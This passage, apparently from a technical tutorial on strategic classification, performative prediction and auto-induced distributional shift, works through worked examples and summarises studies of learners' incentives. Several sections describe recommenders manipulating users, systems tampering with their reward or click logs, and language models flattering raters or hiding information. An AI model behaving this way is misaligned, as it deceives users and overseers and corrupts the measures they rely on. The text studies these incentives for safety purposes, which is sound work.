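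Setting the right cut-off requires knowing what a point costs. If the true cost is 0.05, applicants will add up to 20 points, and a cut-off of 70 wrongly approves 10% of them, as 60 did before. The problem is worse if costs vary. Suppose half of the applicants can add points at 0.1 each and the other half can't add any. Every cut-off from 60 to 70 then gets 5% of applicants wrong, and the lender can only choose how to split the errors between loans to future defaulters and refusals of people who would have repaid. Most models also assume that people know the rule exactly, but people seldom do in practice, as Podimata (2025) notes in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*.

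Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the bar works more generally when costs are "separable". Roughly, each set of features has a number, moving to a set with a higher number costs the difference, and moving to one with a lower number is free. The best rule is then a cut-off on that number, and their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no efficient algorithm can always do it.

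"Strategic Classification" also tested its method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how hard it would be for a spammer to make different changes. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and those assumptions were quite inaccurate.

### Gaming and improvement

In the credit example, added points change an applicant's score but not whether the applicant repays. In real life, some ways of raising a score, such as paying off expensive debts, also make someone a better borrower. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference causally. They treat a person's response to a rule as an intervention, a change made to some of the variables in a causal model, and ask what else changes as a result. Gaming changes the decision but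 leaves the true outcome alone. Improvement changes the true outcome for the better as well. For a whole population, the improvement that a rule f brings about is

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

Miller, Milli and Hardt say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

The same action can be improvement or gaming. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants start contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, and gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The correlation in the company's past records might be the same in both cases.

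A rule can incentivise improvement even if it relies on features that don't cause the outcome, so checking whether the features are causal isn't enough. Suppose that study causes skill, skill raises test scores, and an employer looks only at the scores. A higher score doesn't make anyone more skilled, but if raising study and scores together takes less effort than raising scores alone, people will study. Miller, Milli and Hardt give a mathematical example of this kind. They also prove that designing rules that incentivise improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relations between the variables.

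Retraining can provide some of that causal evidence. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit day, the correlation weakens, and retraining reduces the weight. Applicants respond to a weight on grades by studying harder, which helps them do better at university, so the new data support that weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a suitable rule for breaking ties, repeated retraining eventually identifies the features that affect the outcome. The proof assumes that people actually change their features, because the university can't learn from forged grades whether better grades would have helped.

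Improvement also changes what counts as a good cut-off. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose applicants can really improve their scores by up to r points. If the true dividing line is θ, every cut-off from θ to θ + r gives zero error. In the credit example, that means every cut-off from 60 to 70:

| Added points are | Cut-off | Approved | Wrongly approved | Applicants who would repay, after responding | Who pays for points |
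|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 60 | 50% | 10% | 40% | Those from 50 to 60 |
| Gaming | 70 | 40% | 0% | 40% | Those from 60 to 70 |
| Improvement | 60 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Those from 50 to 60 |
| Improvement | 70 | 40% | 0% | 40% | Those from 60 to 70 |

When the points reflect improvement, the lender makes no errors at either cut-off, but a cut-off of 60 produces more good borrowers. With a cut-off of 70, people between 50 and 60 have no reason to improve, and people between 60 and 70 put in effort that doesn't affect whether they repay.

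Gaming and improvement also cause different kinds of shift. If applicants game a cut-off of 60, the result is concept shift, because applicants who scored 60 used to repay and now almost always default. If they gain the points by improving, applicants who score 60 still repay and only the mix of scores changes, which is covariate shift.

### When people do both

People can often game and improve at the same time. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that the probability of a good outcome depends on a person's features in a fixed way, so when people change their features, their chance of a good outcome rises to that of people who already had those features. Some of them still have bad outcomes, so a lender who treats every change as improvement is too lenient. With a single score, Shrivastava and colleagues prove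 that the best cut-off is at least as high as the one for people who don't respond, and no higher than the one for people who only game. A lender who can't estimate how outcomes depend on features is safer using the rule designed for gaming, which under their assumptions never makes more errors than the rule that ignores people's responses.

They tested three kinds of linear classifier, among others, on simulated responses to real data. These are the results for a US income dataset:

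| Classifier | People who changed their features | People whose outcome turned from bad to good | Error after responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Designed for gaming only | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Designed for gaming and improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The advantage didn't hold on another dataset, Adult, where the classifier designed for gaming alone had a slightly lower error (15.5% against 15.8%). The experiments also build in the assumption that changing a feature has the effect the old correlation suggests. On that assumption, buying books that nobody reads would improve a child's expected grades.

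*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score more. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the cut-off matters. Manipulation adds 10 points for 0.3 units of effort, while improvement adds 20 points for 0.6 units and turns a future defaulter into someone who repays. At a cut-off of 60, loan applicants between 50 and 60 manipulate and then default, and those between 40 and 50 improve. At 70, applicants between 50 and 60 can no longer get a loan by manipulating, so they improve, while those between 60 and 70 manipulate but would have repaid anyway. The same number of people improve under both cut-offs, but at 70 nobody who gets a loan defaults.

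In the full model the increases in score are random. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates people's responses sets a stricter cut-off, which pushes unqualified people towards improving, even though the firm cares only about its own profit. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) extends the choice between gaming and improving to a series of decisions, with harder tests and larger rewards at each level.

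### A special case of performative shift

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, because people's responses to a model θ determine a distribution map D(θ). To draw an example from D(θ), one picks a person from the original population, works out their best response to θ, and records their new features along with their outcome. The performatively optimal model is the rule that makes the fewest errors after people respond, which is the solution to Hardt and colleagues' game.

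A lender who only retrains may never find that rule. Suppose the lender in the credit example starts with a cut-off of 60, and each year picks the cut-off that would have made the fewest errors on last year's records. After the first year, the records contain a cluster of applicants at exactly 60, nearly all of whom default. The best cut-off on those records is just above 60, so the next year's cluster forms there. The cut-off keeps rising until it reaches 65, where half of the cluster repays. The lender then has no reason to raise it further, because doing so would exclude as many good borrowers as bad ones. A cut-off of 65 is performatively stable but wrongly approves 5% of applicants, while the optimal cut-off of 70 makes no errors.

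Many performative shifts involve no strategy. For instance, a borrower who defaults because of a higher interest rate hasn't changed anything to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues also mention models that predict where crime will happen. Police patrol those places more, which deters crime and changes the next set of records. Some people may well change their behaviour because of the patrols, but not to get a better score from the model.

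The two frameworks also make different assumptions. Strategic classification requires a utility function for each person, including the cost of every change, and usually assumes that people choose the response that maximizes it. It then predicts who will respond, by how much, and at what cost to them. Perdomo and colleagues assume only that similar models produce similar data, so they don't need a cost function. Their framework covers many more kinds of reaction, but it doesn't show who bears the cost or whether anyone has improved.

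The distribution of scores can change smoothly even when individual scores jump. An applicant with a score of 50.5 adds 9.5 points to reach a cut-off of 60, but adds none if the cut-off is 61. Few applicants are near the edge, so raising the cut-off by one point moves the distribution by only about 0.2 points in earth mover's distance. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't apply to this example, because it requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and the error rate is neither. Learners that try to anticipate responses face a related difficulty. According to Podimata's survey, in the settings that motivate strategic classification, it is often impossible to find a smooth loss that accounts for people's best responses.

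Optimal rules can be hard to compute as well as to learn. Finding the global optimum in strategic classification is intractable, so *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also studies local optima.

### Retraining a simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on a public credit dataset from Kaggle. They used records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. They let people change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. The lender predicted default using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, into a probability.

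Each simulated person wanted a lower predicted risk, and paid a cost that grew with the square of the change. For the three features they could change, they therefore chose x′ to maximise

−θ · x′ − (1/2ε) ‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. A larger ε makes changes easier, so people move further. Unlike in the credit cut-off example, everyone moves by the same amount, including people whose predicted risk was already low. Under two models with weights θ and θ′, each person ends up at points at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so ε also limits the sensitivity of the distribution map. The simulation kept each person's repayment record fixed, so every change is a case of gaming.

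Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small, but never converged when ε was too large. Perdomo and colleagues also tried having the lender take one small training step at a time instead of fully refitting the model. This converged for small ε too, although none of the runs met the condition under which their theorem guarantees convergence. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, at least for this dataset. In a smaller simulation with two features, retraining reached a stable model close to the optimal one when ε was low, but the models swung back and forth when ε was high.

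The formula generates the borrowers' reactions, so the results show how retraining performs under one assumed kind of gaming and can't tell us how real borrowers behave.

### Whose incentive is it?

In the credit example, an applicant with a score of 55 spends 0.5 to get a loan worth 1, so the applicant has an incentive to cause the shift. The shift makes the lender's model worse, taking it from no errors to getting 10% of applicants wrong. The simulated lender's model has no incentive to cause the shift either, because retraining doesn't reward it for what borrowers do next.

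Strategic shift can also help a learner, as it does when the university finds out that cars don't matter. But the applicants aren't trying to help. In Bechavod and colleagues' model, people would prefer the learner to emphasise whatever is easiest to change, even if it has nothing to do with the outcome.

Training can also give the model an incentive to cause shift if it takes people's responses into account. If a lender compares cut-offs of 60 and 70 by the errors each would make after applicants respond, it is choosing partly between the shifts those cut-offs would cause. Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm similarly works out how people would respond to the current model and adjusts the model accordingly. The incentive comes from the training objective the developers chose. Applicants have the same reasons to add points whether or not the lender anticipates their response.

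## Shift a learner is rewarded for causing

Suppose a news site's recommender system predicts which articles each reader will click, and its developers score it by how often it is right. Half of the readers have settled tastes, and the system is right about them 80% of the time. The other half read widely, and it is right about them 60% of the time (the numbers are invented). Its overall accuracy is 70%. If wide readers leave until they make up only a fifth of the audience, accuracy rises to

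0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

even though the system predicts neither group any better than before. In the credit example, the lender's model lost accuracy when applicants reacted to it. Here the model would gain accuracy from the shift, and it can help to cause the shift, because it chooses what the wide readers see.

### What "auto-induced" means

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) with recommenders like this in mind. They define it as distributional shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour, whether or not the learner gains from it. A recommender causes ADS if it bores its wide readers until they leave, and also if it attracts many new wide readers and becomes less accurate as a result.

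Their wording elsewhere makes this easy to miss. The introduction to their paper says a learner can score better by predicting users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict, and it uses the name ADS for the second, as if ADS always helped the learner. The abstract describes a change in the algorithm's "own inputs", which would be P(x) alone, but in their experiments they also count changes in what a given type of reader clicks, which is P(y|x). The broad definition fits the rest of their argument best, since they treat incentives separately and say that ADS is neither good nor bad in itself. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the term for a plain feedback loop, in which a recommender gives some items more exposure, people choose them more often, and preferences across the user base shift.

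### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would improve its measured performance. The news site's system has an incentive to drive some readers away because they are harder to predict than others. If it were right about every reader 70% of the time, changing the mix of readers wouldn't change its accuracy, so it would have no such incentive.

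An incentive for a behaviour is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would perform that behaviour more often than chance would explain. Otherwise it is hidden. Suppose the recommender can drive off wide readers by putting dull articles at the top of their page for a month. During that month it is right about them only 50% of the time, because they don't click what it puts forward, and its overall accuracy falls to 65%. Then they leave and accuracy rises to 76%. A myopic learner, which trains only on the immediate result of each prediction, gets a worse score for every dull article and no reward for the later rise, so the incentive is present but hidden from it. If training instead rewards accuracy over the whole year, the incentive is revealed, because driving wide readers away gives an average of 75%, compared with 70% for leaving them alone.

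Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on a test if it could fit the test answers, so developers keep the test set out of its training data. The incentive still exists, but the model can't learn to act on it.

An incentive is pursued if the learner acts on it. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because it is too hard to work out which articles make people leave, because the learner has had too little data, or because changing individual readers' interests earns more reward than losing those readers. So if a recommender keeps the people who read widely, an observer can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the system isn't good enough yet to pursue it. The difference matters because a larger model with the same training might start to drive those readers away if the incentive is revealed, but not if it is hidden.

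Read literally, the definition of "pursued" awkwardly includes accidents. A recommender that predicts badly for people who read widely will tend to show them dull articles, and some will leave. By this definition, the system pursues an incentive that is hidden from it, even though training did not favour that result. The comparison with chance in the definition of "revealed" separates such accidents from learned behaviour. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and often prefer the first because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

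### Where ADS and performative shift part ways

If the news site deploys a fixed recommender and its readers' tastes change in response, the change is both performative and auto-induced. The main difference between the two ideas is that in the basic distribution map, the data depend only on the current model and not on what happened earlier, whereas ADS unfolds step by step, often while the learner is still learning. The same recommender can have a mixed audience in January and a uniform one in December because of what it showed readers in between.

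Auto-induced distribution shift covers actions as well as predictions. A robot that learns to open doors starts to see new rooms, so its own behaviour has changed its inputs. This can happen in a simulator during training, before anyone deploys the robot. The basic theory of performative prediction, by contrast, is about a deployed predictive model and the loss it incurs.

Performative shift also includes effects of deployment that don't depend on any particular prediction. If a bank announces that software will now judge applications, some people may go elsewhere before the software has made a single prediction. If the announcement puts off the same people whichever model the bank has bought, the distribution D(θ) is the same for every model θ. No choice of model can then exploit the shift, even though deployment caused it and it therefore isn't ordinary shift.

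*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) describes a process that has room for both outside causes and the learner's own influence. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash, its rule is

next s = F(s, u, η)

where s is the state of the environment, which determines the current data distribution, u is the learner's influence and η is everything that acts from outside. At the news site, u would be the choice of articles and η might be an election campaign. The rule still doesn't contain a reward. To know whether the learner has an incentive to move s in some direction, one also needs to know what its training counts as success.

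### Learning and steering

The two ways of scoring better correspond to two terms in a formula. Suppose model φ is in use and has produced the current data, and a developer is considering a new model θ. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk as follows:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the new model's loss on the current data. The steering term, in square brackets, is the change in that loss when deploying the new model replaces the current data with new data. If the steering term is negative, the shift lowers the model's loss. The equation is true by definition, since the added and subtracted parts cancel, but it shows how much of a low loss comes from each term.

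In the example of the coin whose bias depends on the prediction, the stable model (θ = 0.25) is in use, so the coin lands heads 75% of the time when X = +1. The developer considers replacing this model with the optimal one (θ = 0.333).

| | Keep the stable model | Switch to the optimal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning term: loss on current data | 0.1875 | 0.1944 | +0.0069 |
| Steering term: effect of the new model's deployment | 0 | −0.0111 | −0.0111 |
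| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 | −0.0042 |

On the current coin, the optimal model's prediction of 83.3% is too high by 8.3 percentage points, and the square of 0.083 is the extra 0.0069. Using the model moves the coin to 76.7%. This brings the coin closer to the prediction, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.0025, and makes the coin more predictable, which lowers it by another 0.0086. Together these make up the 0.0111. The optimal model is worse at predicting the current coin, and its error ends up lower only because using it changes the coin.

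Training on data already collected can't find this improvement. The records all come from D(φ) and don't change with θ, so training minimises only the learning term. In the coin example, the slope of that term is zero at θ = 0.25, and training stops there. The slope of the steering term at the same point is −0.1, so raising θ by 0.01 would lower performative risk by about 0.001, but the records contain no information about this effect.

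A model can benefit from steering even when training didn't select for it. The ordinary coin model was trained only on old data, yet its loss fell from 0.21 to 0.194 on deployment, a steering term of −0.016. The term can just as easily be positive, as it is in every round of the example where retraining converges to the worst model. A drop in loss after deployment is therefore poor evidence that training rewarded the model for causing the shift.

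The steering term starts to matter when someone chooses between models by how they perform in use. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls this ex-post optimisation, as opposed to ex-ante optimisation on historical data. A firm can do it by running randomised experiments or A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system, or by explicitly modelling how people will react. Suppose the news site runs two recommenders for a year, each with its own readers. Both train only on past clicks, but one happens to drive away its wide readers by boring them in the first month, and it ends the year with an average accuracy of 75%, against the other's 70%. An editor who keeps the more accurate one has selected for driving readers away, perhaps without noticing that anyone left.

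How much a firm can gain this way depends on what Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power, which is the furthest it could move people's data, on average across people, by its choice of model. Hardt and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain from ex-post optimisation that depends on this power, so a firm that can hardly move its users does about as well by learning from existing data. In their market model, a monopoly can have a lot of performative power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. By that reasoning, the only news site in a town has more to gain from steering its readers than one of several equivalent sites, whose readers can easily switch.

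### Incentives in causal diagrams

Learning and steering are defined for a loss and a distribution map, whereas *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which some nodes are decisions and some are utilities (what the system's training maximises). In the paper's recommender example, the decision is which posts to show. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to polarise the user into clicking more predictably.

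Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper they draw on, gives a formal version. It uses the idea of an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest expected utility. The policy's decision is kept the same, but the variable is given the value it would have had under a different decision. There is a control incentive on the variable if, for every optimal policy, some change of this kind alters expected utility in a situation that can actually arise.

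This example applies the test to invented numbers. Political posts polarise a user, who then clicks on them 60% of the time. A user who isn't polarised clicks on political posts 30% of the time, and everyone clicks on apolitical posts 40% of the time, so the best policy is to show political posts. Suppose the system still shows political posts, but the user has the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. Clicks fall from 60% to 30%, so there is a control incentive on opinions. If polarised users clicked at the same rate as everyone else, changing the user's opinions wouldn't affect clicks, and there would be no such incentive.

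Carey and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and on to a utility. The diagram alone therefore shows whether an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers assigned to the diagram.

An earlier definition of an incentive required only that a system would gain if it could set the variable at will. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it has no means of making that happen. Carey and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring a path from the system's decision to the variable. This requirement also excludes ordinary shift, since no path leads from the crash predictor's output to the weather.

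### Compared with doing nothing

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people whose preferences can change. They represent each state of mind by its own reward function, which gives the person's evaluation of what a system does. A system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their evaluations could develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

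In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and training adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time. Ten rounds of conspiracy theories then score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. By Bob's original standards, the same ten rounds score −1,000.

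Whether the learner has an incentive to convert Bob depends on which Bob's ratings count. If training uses only the original Bob's ratings, the best policy is to leave him alone. If it uses only the final Bob's, converting him is best even when there is just one round. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to adding up the ratings users would give at each moment, because they add up clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

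The arithmetic doesn't show that influencing Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that looks welcome, as when an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user until they feel energised and are glad of the nudges. Calling one case manipulation and the other help requires a judgement about which changes of mind are legitimate.

### Where the definitions disagree

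When a system scored on Bob's ratings over many rounds converts him, it has an incentive to do so under all three approaches. The approaches can give different answers in other cases.

| Case | Krueger and colleagues: incentive to cause shift present? | Carey and colleagues: control incentive on opinions? | Carroll and colleagues: incentive for influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Bob raises the total score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
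| Bob is already a believer and would recover if left alone, but keeping him converted raises the score | Only if preventing a change counts as causing a shift | Yes | Yes |
| Any change in users' opinions would cost clicks, so the best policy is to do nothing | No | Yes | No |
| The system is rewarded only for acting at random, and random posts happen to change opinions | Depends on how one describes the behaviour | No | Yes |

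In the second case, Bob's data show no distribution shift because an ordinary shift and an auto-induced one have cancelled out. The counterfactual test for ordinary shift still detects the system's effect, because Bob would have recovered without the system. Comparing only old data with new data will therefore miss a system that stops people from changing their minds.

The third case arises because Carey and colleagues define a control incentive by whether utility would be different, and a loss counts as a difference. If users who distrust a site click less, their distrust would lower the utility of the site's recommender. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on their opinions, even though its best policy leaves those opinions unchanged.

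The last case is adapted from Carroll and colleagues. Users' opinions aren't part of the score, so there is no control incentive, but the optimal policy still changes those opinions. Krueger and colleagues treat an incentive as being for a particular behaviour. Posting at random improves the score and causes a shift, so there is an incentive for it, but changing people's opinions doesn't improve the score by itself.

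Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose their broad definition, because removing only the direct incentive assumes that accidental side effects are less harmful than rewarded influence. They doubt that this holds in many real settings, and cite a simulated recommender from Farquhar and colleagues (2022). That is a good reason to care about side effects, but a weaker reason to call them incentives. A learner rewarded for randomness can do just as well with random posts that leave everyone's opinions unchanged, if it can find them, whereas training that rewards the sum of Bob's ratings over time favours whatever posts convert him.

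The comparison also requires a definition of doing nothing. For a news feed, this could mean showing an empty page, the newest articles first or the articles with the most votes, and each would affect readers differently. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A control incentive comes closer to what it means for training to reward a shift, because it requires the score to depend on the thing that shifts. But control incentives and Carroll and colleagues' definition both describe optimal policies, and a learner trained on old clicks may never get near the optimal policy for the score its developers report. Krueger and colleagues' distinction between hidden and revealed incentives accounts for this. Training incentivises a shift if the score depends on the shift and the training process passes that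 dependence on to the learner.

### The alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts

Krueger and colleagues give a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision as an example of desirable ADS. When it works, drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system gives 100 warnings and that 90 of those situations would have ended in a crash without them. If drivers avoid 80 of the 90 crashes, only 10 of the system's 100 predictions come true.

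If the developers score the alarm by the accuracy of its predictions, every crash it prevents counts as a wrong prediction. An alarm that sounds too late for anyone to react would be right 90% of the time. Retraining on the new records could also make the alarm less useful, because they show that the situations in which it sounds are now fairly safe, and a model fitted to them might stop sounding it. If the developers instead score the alarm by how few crashes happen, training rewards it for preventing them. The shift is the same and equally desirable under both scores, but only the second gives the learner an incentive to cause it.

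A harmful shift can also go unrewarded. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma because such patients in the records had received more aggressive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction and gave them less care would cause deaths, and the model would not be rewarded for this shift because its predictions would turn out to be wrong.

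### Learners that are meant to change the world

The separation is even clearer in reinforcement learning, where the learner is usually meant to change its surroundings. Krueger and colleagues sort learners by whether they have an incentive to cause auto-induced distribution shift and whether the designers want them to pursue it.

| Kind of learning | Incentive for ADS | Should the learner pursue it? |
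|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Present | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning that is meant to be myopic | Present | No |
| Supervised learning on a fixed distribution | Absent | Does not arise |
| Supervised learning whose predictions affect later data | Present | No |

The "yes" in the first row needs qualifying. A cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera shows little dirt can vacuum a room, or it can shut the door on a messy one and stay in the corridor. Both actions change what it sees, and training rewards both, but its owner wants only the first. Krueger and colleagues treat this sort of gap as a specification problem, because the score specifies the goal but not which means are acceptable. They add that real applications of reinforcement learning aim at the behaviour the designer intends, and that a high reward is only a stand-in for it. To judge whether a system is misaligned,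 one therefore has to know whether its designers wanted the score to rise in that way, as well as whether training rewards the shift.

### Changing the score instead of the data

A learner might also raise its score by interfering with the scoring. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a reinforcement learning agent that takes direct control of its reward mechanism. Suppose the news recommender gained access to the site's servers and overwrote its accuracy figure with 100%. Its readers and their clicks would not change, so P(x, y) would not shift. The split into learning and steering doesn't cover this case either, because it lets the data depend on the model but keeps the loss function fixed. A causal influence diagram can represent it with the scoring mechanism as a node between the decision and the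 utility, and the usual test for a control incentive then applies.

The case would be less clear if the recommender falsified the click log instead. Readers would behave as before, but the recorded outcomes would be false, and the learner's data would shift because the next model trains on them.

Distribution shift is even harder to distinguish from reward tampering when people provide the reward. Bob's ratings are the system's reward, so a system that changes what Bob likes changes both its data and its reward. Krueger and colleagues count news selection that manipulates users' interests as tampering with a human-generated reward signal. The same overlap arises when developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, without special measures, such training may lead the model to win raters over by any available means, including flattery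 and hiding information. If the model leads raters to prefer flattering answers, it has changed both its data and its reward.

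## Experiments on learners that could gain by changing their data

Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" to tell whether an incentive is hidden from a learner or just too hard for it to pursue. These are environments so simple that a learner should have no trouble pursuing any incentive that its training reveals. In each test, a learner can raise its score by changing its own future data. Its designers don't want this, so a learner that does it fails the test.

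### A wrong prediction that pays off later

In the supervised learning test, the learner gets no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last guess for the second number was above 0.5. In that case the first number is certain to be 0. (The introduction to the paper swaps the two numbers, but the formal description has them this way round.)

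Suppose σ² is 1, and add up the squared errors on the two numbers. A learner that always guesses 0 and 0 has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. For a learner that always guesses 0 and a shade over 0.5, the expected loss is about

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25

The wrong guess costs an extra 0.25 now and saves 1 at the next step.

Gradient descent on the current loss alone always pushes the second guess towards 0. It doesn't take into account the reduction in loss at the next step, and learners trained this way almost never acted on the incentive.

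### Selecting among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it ranks the learners by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies all the learners' settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, which in this test are the two guesses. Ordinary training within an interval is the inner loop, and selection between intervals is the outer loop.

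In the supervised test, the outer loop ranks learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. If one learner's second guess happened to be above 0.5, its first number is now certain and its expected loss is about 1.25, against 2 for the others, so the outer loop copies it. The inner loop keeps pulling the copies' second guesses back towards 0, but the outer loop keeps favouring learners whose second guesses are still above 0.5. This is the same kind of selection as when the editor compares two recommenders after a year and keeps the more accurate one.

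With large populations, learners often failed the test. Their loss function was unchanged, and they differed from the learners that passed only in the outer loop. The data also changed, since the first number stopped varying. This is direct evidence that adding selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, although Krueger and colleagues had to design the environment to contain that incentive.

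### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here an agent plays each round against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its reward is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

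Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did on the previous step. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

The test checks whether a learner that is meant to be myopic really is. The agent has a discount factor of zero, meaning that its training gives no weight to later rewards, so it should defect to pass. Cooperation is a sign that the myopia has failed.

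The inner loop used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. REINFORCE alone almost always led to defection, but agents often learned to cooperate when population-based training was added. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found more cooperation with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals create more chances for that agent to be copied.

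One explanation is that selection works on a longer timescale than the inner loop. After several steps, a cooperative agent benefits from its own past cooperation, and selection favors it for those benefits. But cooperation also appeared when T was 1 and selection depended on only a single step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them starts to defect and earns 1/2, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because its environment still benefits from the replaced agent's cooperation, but the original defector now earns −1/2. If one follows the same rules for another step, both defectors earn −1/2 because both defected at the previous step, while the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. At any single step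 a defector earns more than it would have by cooperating, but agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, and selection favours them because of that earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. First they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, as the timescale explanation predicts.

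### Cooperation without any outer loop

Krueger and colleagues tested the other explanation, the correlation between an agent's present and past actions, by using Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and with a discount factor of zero, this estimate is the average reward the action has earned so far. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average, but a tenth of the time it picks at random.

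If the previous action were equally likely to have been either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually takes its favourite action tends to repeat itself. Suppose it repeats its previous action with probability p, whichever action that was. From the reward table, the averages are

defecting: −½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ − p

cooperating: 0 · p − 1 · (1 − p) = p − 1

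Cooperating has the higher average reward whenever p is above 3/4. At p = 0.9, it averages −0.1, compared with −0.4 for defecting. The agent credits cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation produced, even though switching to defection would raise its reward at any step.

In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, had 10 failures, and cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, to get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to begin each run as if the agent had just cooperated, and give it one made-up memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The runs therefore show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often non-myopic behaviour would occur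 in practice.

### Moving learners between environments

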